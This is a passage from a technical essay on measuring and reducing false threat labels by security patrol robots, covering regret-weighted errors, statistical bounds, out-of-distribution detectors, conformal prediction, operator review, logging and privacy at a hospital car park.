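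Taiwo and Ekechi also separated mistakes in the decision rule from mistakes in sensing by running the rule on positions that people had marked by hand. One rule used only a pedestrian's distance to the left or right of the robot, so the robot stopped for people directly in front of it at any distance. Even with the hand-marked positions, only 7.5% to 20% of its stops were necessary, depending on the scene, so more training footage couldn't have fixed the problem. A patrol team can test a loitering rule the same way by giving it the correct waiting times and seeing whether it still flags a nurse waiting for her lift home.

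The team should report several rates from the same log. Ten false labels among 2,000 harmless people is a rate of 0.5% per encounter, which a buyer can use to compare sites with different numbers of visitors. If those ten labels occur over a ten-hour night, the rate is one an hour, which a guard can use to estimate the workload. The hourly rate can also reveal a weakness that other measures miss, as it did for Rashidi's detectors, some of which had respectable AUC values on familiar scenes.

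The team should report the false label rate for each group to show who is mislabeled most often. If 4 of the 10 false labels went to the 20 wheelchair users present that night, their rate was 20%, compared with 0.3% for everyone else. The team should also report what happened after each label. For example, seven may have only been logged, while two may have led to a recorded warning and one may have brought a guard.

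A team testing a VLM has to count the people it falsely flags rather than the questions it answers wrongly. For each of 50 normal videos, Cavasin and colleagues asked their models about 13 kinds of crime, each worded in three ways. They counted every "yes" as a false alert, though they accept that some of the flagged frames might deserve an operator's attention. If a model wrongly answered "yes" to 1% of questions and its errors were independent, asking 13 questions about one person would have a 12% chance of producing at least one false alert.

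### Weighing errors by what the robot does

Some false labels do far more harm than others. Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, measure the effect of a mistaken prediction on a robot's decision by its regret. Let *h* be what the people around the robot actually did, â the action the robot took, and *R*(*a*, *h*) the score that its planning software would give to any action *a* in that situation. Then

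regret = (highest *R*(*a*, *h*) of any action *a*) − *R*(â, *h*)

The regret is zero if the robot could not have done better even with perfect knowledge of what people would do. In *System-Level Anomalies*, a set of lecture slides, Bajcsy compares two equally inaccurate predictions about other road users. One hardly matters because the robot would have done the same thing with a correct prediction, while the other has high regret because the robot should have slowed down.

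Scores from different situations may not be comparable. In one of Nakamura and colleagues' simulations, a car expected a stopped truck to pull away and hit it while changing lanes. In another, it swerved sharply around traffic at a junction. The regrets were almost equal, at 11.4 and 11.7, even though only the first car crashed. They therefore convert the scores into probabilities, with

*P*(*a* | *h*) = exp(*R*(*a*, *h*)) / (sum of exp(*R*) over all the actions considered)

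and use *P* in place of *R* in the formula for regret. The crash then has a regret of 0.56 and the swerve 0.34. This version also works for planners that choose actions by probability and have no explicit score. Nakamura and colleagues tried one on a small wheeled robot that met a person on foot. The robot had no regret when it mispredicted the person's path but still reached its goal, and high regret when a misprediction led to a collision.

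To apply the original version to false threat labels, a patrol team could score leaving a harmless person alone as 0 and subtract 1 for shining a light on the person, 10 for playing a recorded warning and 100 for calling a guard. A robot that falsely labels ten people a night and only shines a light on each has a total regret of 10. A robot that falsely labels two people, warns one and calls a guard about the other has a total regret of 110, so it does worse despite making fewer errors.

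These numbers depend on who sets them, and the hospital and the nurse might disagree about how large the penalty for calling a guard should be. Nakamura and colleagues calculate regret from the preferences built into the robot's planner. If a patrol robot's planner assigns no penalty to frightening people, every pointless warning has zero regret. The testing team therefore needs a separate set of penalties, and should ask people who use the car park to help choose them.

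### What a test without errors can prove

Suppose the robot gives no false threat labels in 3,000 independent encounters with harmless people. Its true error rate could still be above zero. Let *p* be the chance of a false label in one encounter. The chance of no false labels in *n* encounters is then

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. Any higher error rate would produce such a clean result less than 5% of the time. Taking logarithms gives

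*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.00

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a robot gives no false threat labels in *n* independent test encounters, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. With *n* = 3,000, the bound is 0.1%, so a car park robot that meets 2,000 people a night could still average two false threat labels a night. To show that it gives fewer than one a week, the team would need 42,000 encounters without an error, or 21 nights of testing in that car park. A single false label in the test raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

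The bound also applies to smaller groups. If 30 of the 3,000 people used wheelchairs, the test shows only that the error rate for wheelchair users is below about 10%. In *HABIT*, avoiding collisions in all 43 cases leaves an upper bound of about 7% on the failure rate, even if the cases were independent.

Counting frames instead of people makes the upper bound on the error rate meaningless. Ten people who each stay in view for 30 seconds produce 3,000 frames at ten frames a second. If the robot makes no errors, a team that treats the frames as independent will claim an error rate below 0.1%, but ten people give an upper bound of about 26%. Repeat visitors also weaken the bound, though less severely.

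The bound assumes that the people in the test are a random sample of those the robot will meet. A team that tests only on dry October afternoons might never meet the 5% of people whose behaviour the training data leave out. In the earlier example, that group received 20 false labels a night, ten times what the bound seems to allow for everyone. More tests on October afternoons would lower the calculated bound but still wouldn't account for that group's false labels.

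Clips that the team chose or staged can't support the bound either, because they aren't a random sample of real encounters. They help find particular weaknesses, but the overall rate has to be estimated from a silent trial. The team must also freeze the software before testing. If it sees a false label, raises the threshold and runs the same recordings again, a clean result shows only that the new threshold works on those recordings.

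### Standards and law

*Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a survey of software testing in robotics, points out that safety testing often has no universal rules and depends on context. Existing robot standards deal mainly with hazards. ISO 10218 (revised 2025) covers industrial robots, and ISO 13482 (2014) covers personal care robots but excludes military robots and those used by public forces. Neither standard limits how often a robot may mistake a harmless person for a threat.

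ISO 21448, published in 2022, comes closer to the problem, but it applies to road vehicles. It covers danger that arises when nothing has broken but the design or sensors are inadequate for the situation, as when Uber's software made no allowance for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Makers must assess known dangerous situations and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable. A patrol-robot maker could use this method for false threat labels, but the standard doesn't require it to.

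Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules for the data used to train, validate and test systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. It must also take account of where people will use the system and how people behave there. Providers must check the data for bias and gaps. Under these rules, a set of clips with no wheelchair users would be hard to defend for a hospital robot.

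The data rules don't yet apply, because a law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Annex III includes remote biometric identification and some police uses, but not private security in general, so a privately run car-park robot that judges only behaviour may fall outside the list. If it does, the hospital would have to write any requirements for representative data into its contract with the maker.

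## Detecting unfamiliar behaviour in operation and correcting the system

A hospital robot that did well in tests can later meet people who are unlike anyone in its data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector runs alongside the classifier and estimates whether an input is too unfamiliar for the classifier's output to be reliable. It scores each input and compares the score with a threshold, which engineers often set so that 95% of familiar examples pass.

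### Four detectors and a man on crutches

Suppose a man on crutches leaves the hospital at night, sees his taxi driving off and waves one crutch above his head. The robot's training clips show people swinging bats but nobody on crutches. The classifier gives the man a raw score, called a logit, of 4 for "threat" and −1 for "no threat".

The simplest detector uses the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability of the leading class. If *f*ᵢ(*x*) is the logit for class *i*, then

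maximum softmax probability = highest exp(*f*ᵢ(*x*)) / (sum of exp(*f*ⱼ(*x*)) over all classes *j*)

A low maximum softmax probability suggests an unfamiliar input. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) uses this test as a baseline but warns that the probability alone is a misleading measure of confidence. The man's maximum probability is 0.993, so a detector that flags values below 0.9 misses him. If his logits were 4 and 3.5, the value would be only 0.62 and the detector would flag him.

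The energy score also uses the size of the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it as

*E*(*x*) = −*T* log(sum of exp(*f*ᵢ(*x*)/*T*) over all classes *i*)

where *T* is a constant, set to 1 here. Training tends to lower the energy of familiar examples, so high energy suggests an unfamiliar one. The man's energy is −4.01. If 95% of familiar people have an energy below −6, the detector flags him.

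With *T* = 1, the logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals the energy plus the largest logit. Softmax probabilities therefore reflect the differences between logits but not their overall size. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a familiar and an unfamiliar image had nearly equal maximum softmax probabilities (1.0 and 0.99) but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. The energy score can still fail when a classifier extrapolates. If the man waves the crutch faster and the "threat" logit rises to 12, the energy falls to about −12 and the system treats him as very familiar.

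A third detector measures how far a person is from the training examples. Let φ(*x*) be the list of numbers, or features, that the network computes just before the logits. Let *μ*_c be the average list for class *c*, and let *S* be the covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary together within classes. The squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is

*d*(*x*) = smallest (φ(*x*) − *μ*_c)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (φ(*x*) − *μ*_c) over all classes *c*

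With two uncorrelated features, this is the sum of the squared distances from the class average, in standard deviations. If the man is 3 standard deviations away on one feature and 4 on the other, his distance is 9 + 16 = 25. If the features followed bell curves, about 95% of familiar people would score below 6, so the detector flags him.

Real features often don't follow those curves. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that some networks produce feature lists with very different geometric lengths, and that unfamiliar images with short lists tend to pass as familiar. They reduced the problem by dividing each list by its length. The detector can also fail because the network has no feature for crutches and groups the man with people swinging bats. Similarly, Khanal and Zhou (2026), in *Severe Domain Shift in Skeleton-Based Action Recognition*, found that a classifier trained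 on studio recordings placed clips from gyms inside the clusters of familiar actions.

Measuring ensemble disagreement requires several networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. Suppose five of them give the man threat probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.85, 0.30 and 0.10. The standard deviation, one measure of disagreement, is about 0.37. If it is usually below 0.05 for familiar people, the detector flags him. But all five may have learned from the same clips that a raised pole means an attack. They would then agree, and the detector would miss him. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), networks trained on handwritten digits agreed most about the letter I, which looks like a 1.

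### How many unfamiliar inputs get through

Researchers often set a detector's threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass, then report the share of unfamiliar images that also pass, called the false-positive rate. A detector that ignored the image would have a false-positive rate of 95%.

Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, tested 21 detectors on 655 photographs of things that belong to none of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard image collection. All the photographs came from ImageNet itself, where people had given them the wrong label. One shows a fish called a Denison barb, labelled "electric ray". These are the results for five detectors on the network that classified ImageNet most accurately:

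| Detector | Unfamiliar images accepted |
| --- | --- |
| Maximum softmax probability | 70.5% |
| Energy | 67.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 66.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance with normalised features | 65.0% |
| Distance to nearest training examples | 75.3% |

With the same network, the best detector accepted as familiar only 16.9% of the images in NINCO, an older benchmark, and 1.2% in a collection of plants. How closely unfamiliar things resembled familiar ones therefore mattered far more than which of these five detectors was used. *ICONIC-444* (2026), a benchmark of industrial images, gives a more extreme example. In a task about almonds, the detector with the best average results accepted 93.4% of rye flakes as familiar. A man waving a crutch probably looks similar to a man swinging a bat, so the higher rates are the better guide to his case.

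VLMs can compare an image with both the names of familiar classes and a list of names for other things. When a language model filled that list with look-alikes, eight VLMs accepted an average of 58.6% of Rozumnyi and colleagues' images of unfamiliar things as familiar, and the best accepted just over 51%. When the list contained the correct names, the average fell to 13.8%. The models could therefore recognise most of the unfamiliar things, but only when the list named them. A list for the car park would help the man much more if it included "person on crutches".

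The term "false positive" can also mean the opposite. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) treats unfamiliar images as the positives, so its false positives are familiar images that the detector flags. A customer needs both rates to estimate how many unfamiliar people the robot will misjudge and how many needless checks it will request. None of the roughly 40 methods compared in the paper was best on every dataset, and all of them struggled when the familiar images included blurred or restyled versions, which a detector should accept. Rain in the car park could cause the same difficulty.

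Khanal and Zhou's experiment is closer to a patrol robot's task because it involves human movement. Their classifier recognised 63.2% of actions from three-dimensional skeletons recorded in a studio, but only 1.6% from two-dimensional skeletons that software had estimated from gym videos. The detectors separated the two sources well, with an AUC of 0.943 for maximum softmax probability, 0.902 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.981 for ensemble disagreement. Yet even when the classifier kept only the half of the gym clips on which it was most confident, at least 98% of its answers were wrong.

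They conclude that a high AUC does not make a system safe. That is true, but the detectors could hardly have done well on this test, because only 1.6% of all answers were correct. Even a perfect ranking would have left 96.8% of the accepted half wrong. The detectors could still have been useful for rejecting most of the gym clips. A patrol team could use them this way to learn that a new site is unfamiliar, but not to choose which threat labels to trust there.

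### Conformal prediction and its condition

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers, and guarantees how often the set contains the correct one. For a threat classifier, the procedure could be:

1. Hold back *n* labelled encounters from training, as a calibration set.
2. Score each one as 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label.
3. Sort the scores and find the one in position (1 − ε)(*n* + 1), rounded up, where ε is the acceptable error rate. Call it α.
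4. For a new person, keep every label whose score would be α or less.

With *n* = 9,999 and ε = 0.002, α is the 9,980th smallest score. Suppose α is 0.70. The set then includes every label with a probability of at least 0.30. The woman looking for her keys has a threat score of 0.64, which leaves 0.36 for "no threat". Her set therefore contains both labels, which the robot can treat as "don't know".

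The guarantee holds if the new encounter comes from the same mix as the 9,999 others. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 10,000 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 99.8% chance of being among the lowest 9,980.

This argument requires the new encounter to be exchangeable with the calibration encounters, which means that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Encounters in December aren't exchangeable with a calibration set from October. If 5% of December's visitors are of unfamiliar kinds, and their prediction sets omit the correct label 20% of the time, the overall error rate rises to about 1.2%, six times the guaranteed rate. The man on crutches would be one of the errors, since his score of 0.993 leaves "threat" as the only label in his set.

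The guarantee also holds only on average across all visitors. If one visitor in 100,000 is a threat, a system could omit the label "threat" from every set and still be right more than 99.8% of the time. The team can calibrate separately on threats, but it would need at least 499 examples to guarantee 99.8% accuracy for them. Staged threats may also not be exchangeable with real ones.

### An OOD detector beside a robot arm

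*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* describes a system meant to keep a robot arm from hitting people, not to judge whether they are threats. The software uses two cameras to estimate the positions of 13 joints on a person's body 25 times a second. From the last 50 poses it predicts the next 10, which cover 0.4 seconds, and estimates how uncertain each predicted position is. Conformal prediction turns each estimate into a sphere that should contain the joint 99.99% of the time. The arm starts a movement only if it can stop before reaching the space that the person might occupy. The 99.99% figure depends on new situations resembling the calibration data. Unfamiliar situations are unlikely to do so, so the system also has an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector.

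The out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, which uses the networks' gradients, checks both the camera image and the sequence of poses. Each prediction needs 50 valid poses, so discarding every flagged image would make 92.3% of predictions fail if the detector flagged 5% of images independently. The software therefore replaces a rejected pose with the one it had predicted for that moment, and accepts a new motion prediction only after three valid images in a row. The guarantee doesn't cover these substituted poses, although the researchers expect them to be safer than unfamiliar inputs.

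In tests on Human3.6M, a public collection of recorded human movement, the system's median sphere had a volume of 0.090 cubic metres, compared with 0.686 under the industrial standard's assumption that any body part can move at 2 metres per second. The spheres missed the joint 0.016% of the time, more than the intended 0.01%, possibly because the calibration and test recordings came from different people. Without conformal calibration, the miss rate was 0.68%.

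The researchers then simulated a workplace in which a person is in the arm's path for 2.3 minutes an hour. They estimated, with 99.999% confidence, that the system would have fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. That estimate applies only to the movements and positions in their test.

The OOD detector contributed little to this safety result. Filtering out the inputs it flagged removed only 2 of 436 prediction failures, and the estimated danger did not fall. Substituting predicted poses did help keep the system running. It reduced the share of moments without enough valid poses from 16.57% to 12.63%, which the study reports as a 24% reduction in interruptions. The study's introduction attributes this reduction to real-world operation, but the figures come from the recorded data. The average error in joint position rose by 1.9%.

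The researchers tested how well the detector recognises unfamiliar inputs on pictures of tigers and on human movements with the frames shuffled. Its AUCs were 0.998 and 0.986 respectively, but neither test shows whether it would flag an unusual person, such as a man waving a crutch, as unfamiliar.

The detector was also slow. The whole process took a median of 65.9 milliseconds per image on a powerful desktop computer, including 45.5 milliseconds for the two OOD checks. New images arrived every 40 milliseconds, so the software would fall behind if it finished each image before starting the next. A patrol robot could check fewer images, since it can usually take a second or two to decide whether someone is a threat, but its onboard computer would probably be slower.

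### What to do about an unfamiliar person

Müller and Hein list three possible responses to an unfamiliar input: ask a human, move to a safe state or make no prediction. A patrol robot can combine them. It withholds the man's threat label, so no warning plays. It then slows down, stays ten metres away and moves to one side until the camera shows the other crutch under his arm. If his behaviour still seems unfamiliar after a few seconds, the robot sends the video to an operator. It should label the video "unfamiliar behaviour" rather than "possible threat", because an operator who expects a threat is more likely to see one.

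A robot that circles someone to get a better view of unfamiliar behaviour may frighten him, so the maker should limit how long it looks and how close it comes. Stopping is safe for a robot arm behind a fence, but less safe if the robot is blocking a hospital entrance.

Critics could object that withholding threat labels from unfamiliar people lets real attackers through, since they may look unfamiliar too, and that asking about every unfamiliar person would overwhelm the operator. In the earlier car park example, the classifier falsely labels 9.5 of the 1,900 familiar people and 20 of the 100 unfamiliar people as threats on an average night, and correctly labels 0.019 real threats.

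If the OOD threshold passes 95% of familiar people and flags 60% of unfamiliar ones, the detector flags about 155 people a night. In a ten-hour night, the operator would have to check one every four minutes. But the operator only needs to check people who have both a threat label and an OOD flag. If familiar people with a false threat label are no more likely to be flagged than other familiar people, the operator would check an average of 12 unfamiliar people and 0.5 familiar ones a night, or one person every 48 minutes.

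Now suppose a stricter threshold lets only 80% of familiar people pass but catches 85% of unfamiliar ones. The two settings also flag 40% and 65% of real threats. The operator wrongly confirms 5% of the false labels and wrongly dismisses 10% of the real threats. A pointless warning to a harmless person costs 1, and an operator's check costs 0.1. All these figures are invented, and the results are averages per night:

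| OOD threshold | Operator checks | Pointless warnings | Cost of both | Threats dismissed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No detector | 0 | 29.5 | 29.5 | 0 |
| 95% of familiar people pass | 12.5 | 17.6 | 18.9 | 0.00076 |
| 80% of familiar people pass | 18.9 | 11.5 | 13.4 | 0.0012 |

The best threshold depends on how many pointless warnings would be as bad as one missed threat. If the number is below about 11,500, the stricter threshold is best. Between about 11,500 and 14,000, the looser one is best. Above about 14,000, the robot should ignore the detector and act on every label. A customer worried about broken car windows could reasonably choose differently from one worried about stabbings.

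The objection about missed threats is much stronger when no operator is available. If the robot dropped the withheld labels, it would miss a real threat about once every 130 nights at the looser threshold, compared with once every 1,300 nights with an operator. The detector may also be weaker than this example assumes. If it caught only 35% of unfamiliar people, like the best detector in the table of benchmark results, 13 of the 20 false labels given to them would still lead to a warning.

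### Human review and cancelled alerts

People misjudge unfamiliar things too. Before building their benchmark, Rozumnyi and colleagues rechecked 474 images that earlier annotators had judged to contain no object from any ImageNet class, and found that 197 of them (41.6%) did contain one. Two annotators worked independently, using a language model's description, a reverse image search and other evidence, and a third joined them when they disagreed. Even so, they could not settle on a label for 980 of the 2,597 images they checked in total. An operator with ten seconds and one blurred picture of a man in the dark will often be unsure too, and needs a "can't tell" button.

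Operators use their time better if they see the seconds before the alert as well as the moment that caused it. For the man on crutches, those seconds show him leaving the hospital. The screen should hide the threat score until the operator has answered, so that "99%" doesn't influence the decision. The company can also mix in a few old videos with known answers to measure how often operators approve a false label. If that rate rises late in the shift, the company may need fewer alerts or more staff rather than a better classifier.

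Cancelling an alert must also stop any response it has started. At Kenwood High School, the principal reported an alert that reviewers had already cancelled. To prevent this, every recipient should open the same live record of the alert instead of receiving a separate copy of the picture. When an operator cancels the alert, the record should change on every screen, and the robot should stop any warning it is giving. If the alert has already reached the police, the operator should phone the dispatcher and keep the case open until the dispatcher confirms that the officers know about the cancellation.

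Anyone who wants to revive a cancelled alert should have to give new evidence and their own name. A guard who sees a weapon must still be free to call the police at once, but he should report what he has seen himself rather than forward the cancelled alert.

### What the robot should record

A log that contains only alerts can show how many threat labels were false, but not how many threats the robot missed, because a missed threat produces no alert. If the robot labels one threat in a year, the log looks the same whether there was one threat or twenty.

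The team should therefore sample unlabelled encounters as well. Suppose it reviews 10% of the people whose scores fall just below the threshold and 1% of everyone with a lower score. To estimate totals for the site, it counts each reviewed person in the first group as 10 people and each in the second as 100. The robot should also save short video clips at random times, whether or not it detects anyone.

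Random samples are good for finding common mistakes but almost useless for finding missed threats. In the car park, the classifier misses about one threat every 1,000 nights, so a reviewer who samples 1% of unlabelled people would find one about every 100,000 nights. Reports of thefts and assaults are a better source. When someone reports a break-in, the team can find the video and check what score the classifier gave the thief. The team will still miss crimes that nobody reports.

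Reviewers should record the context needed to interpret an action. A label such as "patient waving a crutch at a departing taxi, outside the main entrance, nobody nearby" describes what the training data lack, whereas "man waving a pole" would reinforce the classifier's original mistake. The label should also state the evidence for its interpretation, since "the operator cancelled the alert" is weaker evidence than "the taxi came back and he got in". If the team trained the classifier on operators' quick decisions as if they were facts, it would learn the operators' mistakes.

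### Real, staged and synthetic data

The log will show which kinds of behaviour are missing from the training data, but it may contain only one example of a given kind, such as a single man on crutches. The team can wait for more examples, film volunteers or generate synthetic ones.

Khanal and Zhou's results are the clearest measure of how much real footage can help. Training on labelled gym footage raised the classifier's accuracy on gym exercises from 1.6% to an average of 27.0% over several runs. Retraining that left most of the network unchanged reached only 12.3%. The classifier was first trained on staged studio recordings, so its low starting accuracy suggests that staged data can transfer very badly. But the gym videos also lacked depth information, so the experiment can't separate the effect of staging from that of the different sensor. Filming volunteers in the actual car park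 with the robot's own camera would avoid the sensor mismatch.

Artificially altered images have had smaller effects, although the experiments measured something else. Zhang and colleagues tested whether such images help a network tell familiar photographs from similar unfamiliar ones. With the maximum softmax probability as the detector, the augmentation method AugMix raised the AUC from 0.760 to 0.775. A method that changes the pictures' style lowered it from 0.760 to 0.758.

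Teams can also train the network to recognise unrelated images as unfamiliar. Liu and colleagues did this with small photographs and cut the average share of unfamiliar images accepted as familiar from 33.0% to 3.3%. On larger photographs, Zhang and colleagues found that a related method raised the AUC from 0.833 to 0.848 for unfamiliar images similar to the training images, but lowered it from 0.901 to 0.890 for very different ones. Training on unrelated images, such as pictures of furniture, would probably do little to help the network recognise the man on crutches as unfamiliar.

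None of these experiments measured false threat labels, so a patrol team should make its own comparison. It could train three versions of its classifier, adding 200 clips of people on crutches to the training data for each. The clips would be real for the first version, staged for the second and synthetic for the third. The team would then test all three versions on the same real people, none of whom appear in the training clips. If the staged clips work nearly as well as the real ones, the team can cover the next missing behaviour by filming staged clips in an afternoon.

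### Retesting and drift

Retraining can make a classifier worse at something it used to do well. If the new data contain many harmless people with raised poles, it may start to miss people swinging bats. The team should keep a fixed test set of past false threat labels, missed threats and ordinary encounters, and run every new version on it before release. The team should report the results separately for each group of people, as it did before the first release.

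Retraining also changes the scores that the OOD detector uses. On a second set of videos, Khanal and Zhou's retrained classifier was right 45.7% of the time overall, but only about 15% of the time in its most confident half. If both figures are correct, accepting its most confident answers was worse than accepting a random half of its answers. The team must therefore reset the OOD threshold for each retrained version and check that the people it accepts are labelled more accurately.

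Between releases, the team can watch for drift, a gradual change in the people or conditions that the robot meets. One sign is a change in the weekly share of people whom the detector flags as unfamiliar. With 14,000 encounters a week and a usual share of 5%, random variation would be about 0.2 percentage points if the encounters were independent, so a rise to 6% would deserve attention. It might come from winter coats, a new clinic or a scratched lens, and someone has to look at the video to find out which. The flagged share can stay low even when the camera fails. Müller and Hein found that Mahalanobis detectors often accept plain black or single-colour images as familiar, so the robot needs a separate check that its camera is working.

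### What logging costs in privacy

The car park robot would record about 730,000 encounters a year at 2,000 people a night, nearly all with people who had done nothing wrong. Video of someone arriving at a hospital can reveal an illness, a pregnancy or an injury they want to keep private. The people whose recordings would be most useful for filling coverage gaps, such as those with visible disabilities, may also be the easiest to identify.

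The hospital can reduce the loss of privacy by deleting most video after a set time and keeping only the samples reviewers have chosen. It can also limit who may watch those samples and forbid using them to check staff attendance or identify visitors. If it deletes everything after seven days, though, the team can't examine a theft reported on the eighth. Keeping everything for a year would give the hospital a detailed record of who visited at night. Keeping video for about a month might be a reasonable compromise, if the hospital tells visitors about it.

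A false threat label makes this conflict worse for the person labelled. The video of the man on crutches is among the most useful in the log because the classifier misclassified him, so the team has a reason to keep it long after deleting everyone else's. He should be able to ask the hospital to delete it. The team could then replace it with a video of a volunteer waving a crutch in the same place.
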